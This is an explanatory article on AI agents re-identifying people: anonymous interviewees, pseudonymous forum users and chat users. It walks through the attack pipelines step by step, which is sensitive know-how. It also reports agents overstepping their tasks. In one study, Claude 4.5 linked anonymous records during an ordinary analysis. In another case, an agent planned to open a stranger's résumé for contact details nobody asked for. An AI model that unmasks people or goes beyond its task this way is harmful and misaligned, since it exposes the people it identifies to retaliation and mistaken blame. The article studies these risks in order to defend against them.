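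A junior reviewer's safety may not last, however, because authors can keep the reviews they receive and run later models on them. Fable 5.2 read the ICML reviews six years after they were written. Some reviewers who were students in 2020 have since published dozens of papers, and a model that has learned from those papers may recognise a review that a model could not have attributed in 2020. Reviews written in 2026 could become identifiable in the same way, so a promise of anonymity has to hold against later models too.

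Conference rules that ban language models can make it harder for reviewers to disguise their writing style, because a reviewer who obeys the ban submits their own wording, which is easier to attribute than a rewritten version. The organisers of ICML 2026 randomly assigned reviewers either to a policy that banned language models or to one that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the policies made almost no difference to decisions or scores.

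In the survey that followed, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted to using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one use that it did not allow. The survey did not ask about unmasking people, but if so many reviewers break a rule about how they write, a rule against asking a model who wrote a paper would probably not stop everyone. Such a rule would be even harder to enforce on a rejected author, who can ask a model at home long after the conference has ended.

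## Finding a person by searching the web

An agent that can search the web may identify someone it learned nothing about in training, such as a scientist with one paper and a staff page, if those pages match the clues.

### How an agent narrows the search

Suppose a company publishes interviews about people's work and removes their names. One scientist gives this answer (the scientist and the search results are invented):

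> My doctorate was on how peat bogs recover after wildfires, so I spent three summers flying a drone over burnt moorland. Before that I taught chemistry in a school for six years. The paper came out late because our field station flooded. These days I mostly use AI to fix my plotting code.

The agent first extracts the clues and decides which are worth searching for. Using AI to fix code is so common that it rules out few people. The research topic is much rarer, and scientists usually describe their topics on public pages. A search for former chemistry teachers would return far too many people, so that clue is better for checking a name than for finding one.

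The agent then searches for the topic and the method and reads the results. The first search might return only general articles about peat fires, but one of them includes a technical term for this kind of recovery. A second search with that term finds a paper based on drone images, which gives the agent three authors to check against the interview.

| Clue | Author A | Author B | Author C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
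| Doctorate on peat bogs after fire | Yes, in a library catalogue | No, on satellite images | No, on river chemistry |
| Three summers of drone flights | Fits the dates in the paper | Joined after the fieldwork | Supervised the project |
| Six years teaching chemistry | Six-year gap before the doctorate | No gap | No gap |
| Flooded field station | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The flood suggests that the agent has found the right paper, but it doesn't distinguish between people who used the same station. The doctorate and the fieldwork point to Author A. The six-year gap is only weak support, and an old school staff list naming A would be much stronger. If A's CV showed six years at a bank rather than a school, the agent should search again or abstain.

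Author A could fit every clue and still not be the person in the interview, because the agent compared only the people it could find on the web. Another student may have done similar research and never put anything online.

### The Anthropic interviews

Researchers have tested such agents on a set of real interviews. In December, Anthropic (2025) published transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which its model Claude had asked people how they use AI at work. The company had recruited the participants through crowdworking sites: 1,000 people from a wide range of occupations, 125 people in creative jobs and 125 scientists. All of them had agreed to have their transcripts published, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details.

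Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told the company the next day that she could identify some of the scientists' work. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) describes how she did it. One model picked out the 24 scientist interviews that mentioned published work. Another searched the web for publications that matched each project and rated its confidence in each match, with reasons for and against. An attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

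The agent matched seven interviews with "very high" confidence. Li checked them all by hand and accepted six. The seventh interview's project was probably still under review, but the agent had found earlier papers by mostly the same authors. An interview like this could become identifiable as soon as the new paper comes out.

The six matches were to publications, so they did not always identify the interviewee. Some were theses, which have only one author, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates unless other details, such as the person's role in the project, rule some out.

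Claude made the scientists easier to find by asking them to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final result, then asking follow-up questions that brought out more details. In Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026), Li says that people share information gradually in such a conversation and may not realise how much they have given away.

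In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research in interviews. It named 11 people and refused or abstained in the other 22 cases. The team judged nine of the names correct and rejected two because the interview contradicted the named person's academic profile. The estimated precision is therefore 82%.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also reports six confirmed matches among the scientists, using a Gemini model with web search. In one case, the model found a public profile that expressed the interviewee's research philosophy in almost the same words as the interview. Neither this paper nor Li's discloses any names, so it is unclear whether they identified the same six people.

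Wen and Li later searched for all 1,250 interviewees. On the first pass, their agent gave a high-confidence answer for 124 interviews. It named a person in 61 of these cases, found the Anthropic dataset itself in 60, and found a business in three. When the researchers repeated the 60 searches that had found the dataset, 11 produced a name.

The researchers then ran the search for each named person up to four times. They accepted a match if the same name came up in at least three of the four runs, at least twice with high confidence, and rejected it if different people received high confidence in different runs. Forty-three interviews passed, or 3.4% of the total. The rate was highest among scientists, and only three of the matches were people in creative jobs.

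### What Anthropic had promised

Li asked Anthropic to take the interviews down, at least temporarily, and to ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January 2026, it had clarified the dataset's description but taken no other action.

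This is a reasonable defence of publishing the interviews, but people can agree to publication without agreeing to be named. Claude had told the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Many people would take that as a promise of anonymity, even if Anthropic meant only that it would not attach names itself. For interviews completed since 23 March 2026, Anthropic's terms allow it to publish "de-identified" responses, subject to the choices people make during the session.

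Some of the scientists had good reasons to want anonymity. They admitted doubts about their technical skills, criticised colleagues, or described uses of AI that might break the rules of a journal or an employer.

### Why the counts differ

The results from the Anthropic interviews range from 3.4% to 27%, mainly because the researchers divided by different numbers of people, but also because they defined a match differently. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) reports 53 re-identifiable interviews, ten more than Wen and Li counted, but it accepts a small group of people, such as a paper's coauthors, as a match.

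| Study | Interviews searched | What counted as a match | Matches | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | The publication | 6 | 25% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | A person, judged by hand | 9 | 27% |
| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 | A person or a small group | 53 | 4.2% |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | The same person in at least three of four runs | 43 | 3.4% |

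The first two percentages apply only to scientists who talked about their research. As shares of all 125 scientists, they would be about 5% and 7%. The 3.4% also covers people such as office assistants and truck dispatchers, whose work rarely leaves a detailed public record.

None of the researchers had a list of the participants' real names, so all these counts are estimates. A match that seems plausible when checked by hand may still be wrong. Repeating a search shows that the agent is consistent, but it could make the same mistake four times. The researchers also can't tell how many identifiable people their agents missed.

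The 3.4% figure is probably too low for the best current agents. Wen and Li mostly used GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, and rejected any name that did not come up consistently. A colleague of the interviewee might also recognise details that no search engine could find.

### Hacker News and Reddit users

To measure accuracy properly, researchers need people whose identities they already know. Lermen and colleagues found 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed direct identifiers, then the agent tried to identify the user.

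It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and gave a wrong name for 25, so its precision was 90%. It abstained on almost all the others. At $1 to $4 per profile, each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6.

These users were easier to find than most people with pseudonymous accounts, partly because they had no wish to hide and all had a public professional profile. The edited summaries left out personal websites, account handles and the names of projects they had founded, but kept their employers, universities, colleagues' names, home towns and hobbies. Someone trying to stay anonymous would probably have avoided mentioning many of the details that remained.

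Two smaller tests on Reddit suggest how much this matters:

| Group | People | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacker News users | 338 | 67% | 7% | 90% |
| Reddit academics | 25 | 52% | 20% | 72% |
| Reddit career forum users | 36 | 25% | 3% | 90% |

The career forum users had also made their identities public by posting their LinkedIn profiles to get advice on their CVs. But many of their other comments were about software jobs in general and did not mention an employer or a project. After the researchers removed the direct identifiers, there was often little left to search for. Many ordinary accounts are probably more like these than like the Hacker News profiles.

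Testing the web agent also reveals little about why an attack succeeds, because a commercial search engine does an unknown part of the work. This is one reason the same team built a separate system for matching accounts across databases.

### Interviews with known answers

Wen and Li wanted interviews like Anthropic's, but with known identities. They started with people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users invite questions about their lives and jobs, and who had linked to pages about themselves. A model extracted facts from those pages, and GPT-5.4-mini used them to write interviews. The researchers then removed direct identifiers, including all personal names, from the 822 interviews that make up AgentDoxx.

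Thirty people tried to tell 50 of these synthetic interviews from 50 real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing. They thought about 70% of each kind were real. This shows that the synthetic interviews sound human, but not that they contain the same number of clues as real ones. Real people may reveal less than GPT-5.4-mini, which was told to include as many of the facts as it naturally could and included just over half.

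The researchers tested 15 model configurations, 11 of them with web search, and told each one to identify the interviewee. They blocked search results from r/IAmA so that the models couldn't find the original introduction. An answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the model's list of candidates. The five best configurations were correct in 47.0–48.3% of the interviews. They were two Gemini models, GPT-5.6 Terra at a high reasoning setting, and the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

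More reasoning improved accuracy. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 38.9% with no reasoning to 48.1% at its highest setting, and GPT-5 Mini went from 24.8% to 38.7%. But among the top five agents, the average time per interview ranged from 41 to 258 seconds, with almost no difference in accuracy.

Averaged across the configurations, models correctly named 51% of the professors with high confidence, but only 6% of the actors. A university page and a list of publications can point to one professor, while a film's credits list many actors. The synthetic interviews also contained fewer of the known facts about actors than about professors, perhaps because film credits rarely come up in a conversation about AI at work.

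Wen and Li warn against treating their results as an estimate of the risk to the general population. Everyone in the set had chosen to post information about themselves online. More than half were journalists, filmmakers, company founders or chief executives, professors, or actors, and people in these jobs usually have a public profile. The 3.4% from the Anthropic interviews is closer to the rate for ordinary workers, although it comes from a weaker model and a stricter test.

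### What the search contributes

Three open models could name 15–28% of the interviewees without searching. With search, the agents found people in two ways. In what Wen and Li call discovery, the agent reads the name in a search result and then searches for more about that person. In corroboration, the agent already has a candidate name and searches to check it.

Models with similar accuracy differed in how often they used web search to corroborate a name and how often they used it to discover one. Kimi K3 corroborated a name in 22.4% of the interviews and discovered one in 19.1%. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra at its high setting discovered names three to five times as often as they corroborated them. Blocking web search would therefore protect people much better against some models than against others.

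The hardest part was getting the right person into the search results, which happened for only 53.3% of the interviews even with the best configuration. When the right name appeared, the agents identified the person in 91.2% of cases.

The 91.2% figure slightly overstates how well the agents recognise a stranger, because it includes cases in which the agent already had the right name and searched for it. But it suggests that having many unrelated names in the results gives little protection. People are safer if no page connects their name with the details in the interview, or if search engines rank that page too low for an agent to see.

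Search also led the agents to give high-confidence names more often. Kimi K3 did so for 39.4% of the interviews with search and 12.3% without it, and GLM-5.3 Flash for 35.2% and 5.6%. The precision of these names hardly changed, so both models had mostly withheld high confidence when they lacked evidence.

Without search, DeepSeek-V4 Flash proposed far fewer names but gave high confidence ratings to a much larger share of them. Only 55% of the names it marked "very high" were correct, down from 99% with search. An attacker who had learned to trust the model's confidence ratings with search would be badly misled by them when search was unavailable.

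The six strongest configurations with search were right in 89–97% of the cases where they gave a name with high confidence. An attacker who ignored the less confident answers could still identify perhaps a third of the people in a set like this one, with few mistakes.

### Identification that nobody asked for

In all these tests, the researchers set out to identify people. Ko and colleagues also tested whether an agent might identify someone while doing an ordinary task. They created pairs of tables with ten records each. In each pair, one table was anonymous and the other contained identified people, and exactly one person appeared in both. The tables shared five kinds of information, two of which were distinctive enough to reveal the match.

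In one example, a company wants to know whether customers who write more reviews also spend more money. Answering this requires both tables, but the user doesn't ask who wrote any of the reviews. In two other versions of the task, the user asks for anyone who appears in both tables, or for the anonymous record of one particular customer. The agents had no access to the web. These are the shares of cases in which they found the match:

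| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find one particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

GPT-5 could match the records but seldom did so unless asked. Claude 4.5 usually matched them without being asked. An analyst who did not intend to identify anyone could therefore receive a report that links an anonymous review to a customer, and might pass it on to colleagues.

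The 77% comes from tasks built for a test, so it does not estimate how often this happens at work. Ko and colleagues designed every task to need both tables, which encourages an agent to look for links between them. They also used only ten people per table and left out cases with near-duplicates. A real customer database might contain thousands of people with similar records, which would make an accidental match harder.

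Web access gives an agent more ways to go beyond its task. In one run described in *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), a user asked an agent to summarise a data file. The file would not load, so the agent explored the rest of the website and planned to open somebody's résumé to look for contact details, although the user had not asked about a person. The paper classes this as autonomous doxxing, but it is a single case.

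### Old data and private chats

Ko and colleagues also used agents to repeat two well-known attacks. For the first, they gave agents a few imprecise film ratings and asked them to find the matching subscriber among 1,000 Netflix users. With two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0–60.2% for a version of Narayanan and Shmatikov's program. Claude 4.5 found it 53.3% of the time, and its results varied widely between samples.

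With eight ratings, all the methods were right at least 97% of the time, so the agents' main advantage was that nobody had to design a matching program for them. The full Netflix file was almost 500 times larger than this test set, so two ratings would match many more of its subscribers.

The second attack used search histories that AOL released without names in 2006. The researchers removed histories in which users had apparently searched for their own names, then chose 40 with recurring places, jobs or interests. A Gemini agent with web search proposed a specific person in each successful case, and the researchers found public evidence for ten of these identifications.

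The 40 search histories were chosen because they looked promising, so ten out of 40 does not show how many AOL users an agent could find. Being found could seriously harm a user, because a search history may include questions about an illness, a debt or a divorce, and a name links all of them to a known person. The histories were also about 20 years old, so deleting recent posts would not have helped.

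Chats with an AI system can reveal even more, because the system asks questions and users add details as they answer. Ko and colleagues selected 30 chats with private content from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, masked the direct identifiers and gave all 30 to an agent at once. The agent combined clues about a workplace, a research topic and the timing of events, and named one person.

The chats came from a group of at most 12 possible users linked to the research team, and the agent named a member of that group. The researchers did not know which user had written which session, so checking membership might not have revealed an error if the agent had worked out the group but picked the wrong member.

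### When the agent names the wrong person

Agents often keep searching until they find someone who seems to fit. Wen and Li looked at cases in which the right name appeared in the search results but the agent did not choose it. In 81.6% of these cases, the agent named a wrong person instead of giving a vague description or no name.

Counting low-confidence names, the six strongest configurations proposed more wrong names than correct ones. Many of the wrong names were lower down a list of candidates, but an angry employer or an online mob might investigate everyone on the list.

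High confidence is less reliable for people with little public record. In the Anthropic interviews, the first pass and the repeated searches produced 72 named people, of whom 42 passed the consistency test. Failing this test doesn't prove that a name was wrong, but an attacker who ran the search once would have had many doubtful names.

The Hacker News results could mislead in the same way. Lermen and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated attacker should not make more wrong guesses about average profiles than about the profiles they tested. Even if that is true, precision would fall if fewer account owners could be found online. If only 100 of 1,000 owners could be found, an attacker that correctly named 67% of those 100 and wrongly named 7.4% of all 1,000 would produce 67 right names and 74 wrong ones.

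Researchers have rarely measured such errors. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI tools for investigations that use public sources, found only one system whose developers had measured how often it made things up over a whole task. The rate was 4% under favourable conditions.

A person identified by mistake is likely to resemble the person described. If an agent picked the wrong name from the peat paper's author list, Author B might be blamed for Author A's complaints about their supervisor. The supervisor would have little reason to doubt it, because B worked on the same project and used the same field station. B would also find it hard to prove that someone else gave the interview without exposing A.

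Wen and Li recommend that researchers testing ways to protect people count wrong names as well as right ones. If a change to an interview makes an agent choose B instead of the correct person, A, the number of correct identifications falls, but B is wrongly identified.

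## Matching accounts across large databases

A web agent looks for one person at a time and can find only what its search engine returns. Someone with two large collections of profiles, such as a copy of a forum and a list of job-site members, can instead compare each profile in one with every profile in the other. In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues described a system that does this without web search. They controlled both collections, so they could measure how much each part of the system contributed.

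### The four steps

The system follows the plan of Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack on the Netflix ratings, but language models do much of the work.

| Step | Netflix attack | Lermen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extract | Starts with a ready-made table of films, ratings and dates | A model reads the posts and writes a short profile |
| Search | Scores every record by how well its ratings fit | A program finds the profiles with the closest embeddings |
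| Reason | No such step, so the best-scoring record is the only candidate | A model compares the best few candidates and picks one |
| Calibrate | Accepts the best record if its score is well above the second-best | Accepts a match if a model rates it as plausible enough |

Suppose the veterinary nurse from Portugal also reviews recipes under another username. On the forum, the nurse complains about choir rehearsals and night shifts with sick dogs, while the recipe reviews mention a grandmother's kitchen in Porto and a job at an animal clinic. In the extraction step, a model skips the posts that reveal nothing about the writer and turns the rest into a list of traits. If the two accounts' posts may be years apart, the model favors lasting traits, such as a profession, over temporary ones, such as a recent cold.

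An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Veterinary nurse" and "works at an animal clinic" have no words in common, but their embeddings are close. Programs usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the forum profile's embedding were only three numbers long, say (0.8, 0.6, 0), a candidate at (0.6, 0.8, 0) would score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and one at (0, 0.6, 0.8) would score 0.36. (Multiplying and adding is enough here because each list has a length of 1.)

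These comparisons take little computation. In the largest test, comparing 987 people with about 89,000 accounts produced some 88 million pairs, far too many for a language model to read. Keeping only the 100 closest accounts for each person left fewer than 100,000 pairs.

The reasoning step can use details that a similarity score misses. In an invented example from the paper, the target gave a film 7 out of 10 and praised an actor's fight on a rooftop. One candidate gave the same film 8 and liked the visuals. Another gave it 6 and praised the same actor in the same scene. Both scores are one point from the target's, so the ratings don't distinguish the candidates, but the second candidate's comment is a closer match. In two of the three tests, a stronger model then checked the chosen pair.

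For the last step, the researchers tried two methods. In the first, they asked the model for a confidence score. In the second, a tournament, a cheaper model repeatedly compared two proposed matches and chose the more plausible one. After 15 rounds, each match had a rating similar to a chess player's, and the attacker could accept the highest-rated matches first. The tournament needs many targets, so it is no use to someone trying to identify only one person.

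### Three tests with known answers

To know the right answers, Lermen and colleagues used accounts whose owners had identified themselves, or made two accounts out of one.

The first test used 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News. A model removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts. The system then searched the roughly 89,000 active Hacker News users for the owner of each LinkedIn profile.

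The second test used 9,781 Reddit users who in 2024 posted in r/movies, the largest film forum, and in at least one of five smaller ones, such as r/horror. The researchers treated each user's r/movies posts as one account and their posts in the smaller forums as another. The profiles contained only film reviews. Every user mentioned at least one film in both accounts, and 48% mentioned exactly one.

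For the third test, the team split 5,000 Reddit users' histories in time and removed a year of comments from the middle, so that shared news events wouldn't make the halves easier to match. Each half had at least 100 comments. The system had to match each earlier half to its later half in a pool of 10,000 candidates, 5,000 of which belonged to other people. The task resembles finding someone who abandoned an account and started a new one. The comments came from public data dumps, which any attacker could use.

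### What each step added

These are the recall figures for the first and third tests at 90% and 99% precision. The classical method adapts the Netflix attack.

| Method | LinkedIn to Hacker News, 90% | LinkedIn to Hacker News, 99% | Split in time, 90% | Split in time, 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
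| With reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| With reasoning and tournament | not used | not used | 67.3% | 38.4% |

In the film test, the full system reached 8.5% recall at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%, where the classical method found nobody.

On Hacker News, the reasoning step raised recall at 99% precision from 4.4% to 45.1%. Part of this gain comes from calibration, because the model that checked each match also supplied the confidence score. Search alone was fairly good at finding the right account, but its similarity scores were a poor guide to whether it had done so. In the third test, it ranked the right account first about 60% of the time and in the top 15 about 80%. But when the researchers ranked targets by their best similarity score, those with a match in the pool were hardly more likely to be near the top than those without one.

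The classical method ranked the right Hacker News account first for 5.1% of people, whereas a random guess would be right about once in 89,000 tries. But it had the same problem in a worse form, because it couldn't distinguish its correct matches from its wrong ones.

The classical attack scored near zero in these tests, but it can work well with better data. When Ko and colleagues gave a version of it four slightly inaccurate film ratings, it picked the right Netflix subscriber out of 1,000 about 91% of the time. Lermen and colleagues gave it much poorer data. In the film test, users had an average of 2.5 films in common, and a model had to guess most of the ratings from what people wrote. In the third test, they gave the classical attack only the forums each person had used, but gave the language models the comments. The comparison therefore shows how much an attacker gains by being able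 to use ordinary writing, but is weaker evidence of which method is better at matching the same facts.

### Larger pools, longer histories and more reasoning

The researchers repeated the Hacker News test with smaller pools and used the trend to project recall for larger ones. These figures are for 90% precision:

| Candidate accounts | Search only | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 68.3% |
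| 10,000 | 40.3% | 63.2% |
| 89,000 | 26.6% | 55.2% |
| 1 million (projected) | 12.1% | 45.1% |
| 100 million (projected) | 0% | 27.4% |

With reasoning, each tenfold increase in the pool lowers performance by about nine percentage points. The projection to a million accounts seems reasonable, since a million is only 11 times the largest pool tested, and a similar projection from the third test gives about 35%. The figure for 100 million is little more than a guess. Both projections assume that the pool always contains the right account.

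The paper reports 45.1% recall at 99% precision, but its pool-size results give 33.0% for what appears to be the same test, which casts some doubt on the higher figure. Recall of 45.1% means about 445 correct matches, and 99% precision then allows only four or five wrong ones, so a few extra mistakes at high confidence would move the threshold a long way. The researchers could find the 99% threshold because they knew the right answers, which a real attacker would not.

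People who had discussed more of the same films on both sides were much easier to match:

| Films in common | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Almost half of the users whose accounts had ten or more films in common could be matched from their reviews alone, though few people would think of film taste as a clue to who they are. These users had probably also written more about each film, so the number of shared films may not be the only reason they could be matched.

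More reasoning helped most when there was little evidence or the required precision was high. In the film test, raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort increased recall from 5.2% to 8.5% at 90% precision and doubled it at 99% precision. On Hacker News, it made little difference at 90% precision but increased recall from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99% precision. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so an attacker could now use a considerably stronger model.

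Lermen and colleagues take the benefit of reasoning as some evidence that the models were not simply recalling these people from training. This evidence is weak because Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning also helps models recall stored facts. A better argument is that the system links two accounts by comparing their contents, which a model can do without having been trained on either. Lermen and colleagues also suspect that most training data omits LinkedIn profiles, although it probably includes Hacker News and Reddit.

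### When most accounts have no match

In all the results so far, everyone the system looked for was in the pool. An attacker can rarely assume this. Most people on LinkedIn have no Hacker News account, so any match the system returns for them is wrong.

At 45.1% recall and 99% precision, the system gives a correct match for 451 people in 1,000 and a wrong one for about 4.6 (451 ÷ 99). Suppose it also gives a wrong match for 4.6 in 1,000 of the people who have no account to find. This is what would happen with 100,000 people:

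| Share with a match | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 45,100 | 456 | 99% |
| 10% | 4,510 | 456 | 91% |
| 1% | 451 | 456 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 456 | 9% |

The number of wrong matches stays the same while the correct ones disappear. The error rate could well be higher for people without a match, because there is no correct account to outrank the wrong ones. All 987 people in the Hacker News test had a match, so that test can't show whether this is true.

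The share depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker who has heard a colleague mention having a Hacker News account is in the top row, while a company that runs its whole customer list against the site is much further down. But even a precision of 50% would not deter a scammer who messages all 907 people, and a more careful attacker could check 907 pairs by hand far more easily than 100,000.

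An attacker can also raise the threshold, giving up some correct matches to avoid wrong ones. Lermen and colleagues studied this with the histories split in time, without the tournament step. They added 5,000 people whose later half was not in the pool, and counted how often the system named someone for them anyway. Precision for any share of people with a match then follows from three measured rates:

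precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a match, R is recall, W is the share of people with a match who get a wrong one, and F is the share of people without a match who get one anyway. The table above uses R = 45.1% and sets both W and F to 0.46%.

The researchers used this method to calculate that recall at 90% precision would still be about 9% if only one person in 10,000 had a match. They conclude that such attacks can find some people even when matches are extremely rare.

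A test with 5,000 unmatched people is too small to support this. With one match per 10,000 people, a single false match among the 5,000 would have pushed the calculated precision below a third. The 9% must therefore come from a threshold so strict that the system made no false matches in the test. Finding none in 5,000 is compatible with an actual false-match rate of up to about 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%, at the 95% confidence level.

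Suppose an attacker tries to match 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 have a match. A recall of 9% gives 90 correct matches, but an error rate of 0.06% would add about 6,000 wrong ones, for a precision of 1.5%. The true error rate may be far lower and the researchers may be right, but showing this would require testing millions of unmatched accounts rather than thousands. Their data can guarantee 90% precision only if at least about 6% of people have a match. If 1% do, as in the third row of the table, the guaranteed precision falls to about 60%.

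### Accounts whose owners weren't hiding

The 995 Hacker News accounts in the first test (a few people had more than one) make up about 1% of the site's active users. Like the Hacker News users in the web agent's test, their owners did not want to hide and were probably easier to find than most.

This selection may also have made the correct account easier to pick out from the rest of the pool. If people who link to LinkedIn write more about their careers than other Hacker News users do, fewer of the other accounts will resemble a given LinkedIn profile. The system would probably make more mistakes in a pool of 89,000 professionals who all wrote that much about their careers.

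A commenter on Lermen and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong suggested a test with people who are actively trying to stay anonymous. Volunteers could open a second account, try to keep it separate from their first for a few months and then let researchers look for it.

Splitting one account in two avoids the problem of people who identify themselves, but the person wrote both halves under one name, with one idea of what was safe to say. By contrast, people often open a real second account to discuss something that doesn't fit the first. The film test makes matching easier still, because both halves are about films and anyone whose halves had no film in common was left out. In another way the test is unusually hard, because the system could use only film reviews, while a real attacker would see everything else the person had posted.

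Splitting a user's comments by time is more realistic for someone who drops an old username and keeps posting as before. But that test included only people with at least 200 comments over three years or more, so its 67% recall is not a reliable estimate for someone with a dozen comments.

### Matching anonymous chats

Chatbot companies hold another kind of large database, made up of their users' past chats. Some people send their questions through a proxy service, which passes on the text without their name or internet address. The company can still read the text, and it may have years of earlier chats from the same people under their real accounts.

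In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a provider could link anonymous conversations to earlier ones by the same person. They used two public collections of real conversations, treated the most recent quarter as anonymous and compared it with earlier quarters, mainly using embeddings. Some people in the recent quarter did not appear in the earlier data, so the researchers could count how often the method falsely matched them to someone else.

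The researchers set the threshold so that 10% of these newcomers were wrongly matched at least once. At that threshold, the attack correctly linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of users in a collection of programming sessions and about 10% in WildChat, a general collection. Random guessing succeeded for at most 5% and 1% of users, respectively. The programming figure comes from only about 30 people, who averaged nearly four times as many conversations as the WildChat users.

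The attack is far from dependable on WildChat. With 100 earlier users and 100 newcomers, it would correctly identify ten people and wrongly match ten others, so its precision would be 50% at best. But WildChat is a hard test, since half of its conversations contain 45 words or fewer. In one case, the attack linked two conversations that the same user had five months apart, from among more than 40,000 candidates.

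Older comparison data made the attack less successful, and adding more data did not always help because it also added candidates. In early trials, Pham and colleagues had language models re-rank the proposed matches and saw no improvement. Lermen and colleagues, by contrast, got large gains from reasoning. The results may differ because a 45-word request leaves little to reason about. This suggests that the gains depend on having long profiles to compare, although the trials did not replicate Lermen and colleagues' system.

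The company can also group anonymous conversations by writer without knowing who the writers are, which gives it more clues to each writer's identity than a single conversation would. The best grouping methods scored about 0.4–0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.1–0.3 for simple baselines.

### How much obscurity is left

Lermen and colleagues' conclusion that the practical obscurity of pseudonymous users "no longer holds" is nearly true for a Hacker News regular who writes openly about a career also listed on LinkedIn. But at 90% precision, their system failed to match more than 90% of the film forum users, and Pham and colleagues' attack missed about 90% of the people in WildChat.

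Luc Rocher, whose formulas estimate the chance that a match is correct, argued in the news article *Ai agents unmask anonymous online accounts* that people might wrongly conclude from the results that "privacy is dead". Rocher said the experiments took place in laboratory conditions on carefully prepared data. Rocher also pointed out that nobody has identified Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin, after more than a decade of trying.

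The first point is fair, for the reasons above. The second shows that a very careful person can stay hidden from determined searchers, but most forum users are less careful than Nakamoto and attract less interest. Rocher also remarks that the algorithms are far from matching human investigators, but an algorithm that performs worse than an expert can still identify people whom no expert would have bothered to investigate.

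The researchers have used milder wording. Lermen and colleagues begin the abstract of their conference version by writing that language models "erode" the privacy of pseudonymous accounts, though they end it by claiming that practical obscurity no longer holds. In December 2026, Paleka and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, wrote that agents "erode" the protection that came from the cost of an investigation. "Erode" fits the results better, because how much protection remains depends on how much a person has written, how far their accounts overlap, and whether an attacker has any reason to think that a second account exists.

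## Editing text to protect the people in it

Anyone who publishes an interview, a court ruling or a forum archive can first edit out some of the clues an attacker could use. Editing software traditionally removes names and other direct identifiers. Attackers who use language models mostly work from the clues that remain, so researchers have started using the same models to edit text.

### One passage, five edits

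Suppose a study of AI at work includes this answer (the speaker and the hospital are invented):

> I'm a veterinary nurse at Larkfield Animal Hospital in Durham, and I came here from Porto in 2014. In June I missed my choir's concert because I was up all night with a greyhound that an adder had bitten. The local paper ran a story about her. I use ChatGPT to write up my notes, but my manager doesn't know.

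The last sentence matters most to the study, and all five kinds of editing below would keep it, perhaps with "an AI tool" in place of "ChatGPT". The rest might turn out like this:

| Method | Edited passage | Clues that survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking named entities | I'm a veterinary nurse at [ORGANISATION] in [PLACE], and I came here from [PLACE] in [DATE]. In [DATE] I missed my choir's concert because I was up all night with a greyhound that an adder had bitten. The local paper ran a story about her. | The job, the choir, the move and the greyhound |
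| Masking, then paraphrasing | I moved here from [PLACE] and work as a veterinary nurse. I once skipped a choir performance to sit up with a greyhound recovering from an adder bite, which made the local news. | The same clues in other words |
| Generalising | I work in animal care in the north of England and moved here from abroad. Last year I missed a social event because I was up all night with a sick animal. | A line of work, a region and a move |
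| Substituting false details | I'm a veterinary nurse at Ashbrook Animal Hospital in Exeter, and I came here from Naples in 2011. In March I missed my orchestra's concert because I was up all night with a spaniel that had eaten rat poison. | The job, and any true detail left elsewhere in the interview |
| Rewriting against a simulated attacker | I work with animals and moved here some years ago. I recently missed a concert because I was up all night with a greyhound that had a rare injury. The local paper ran a story about her. | The greyhound and the newspaper story |

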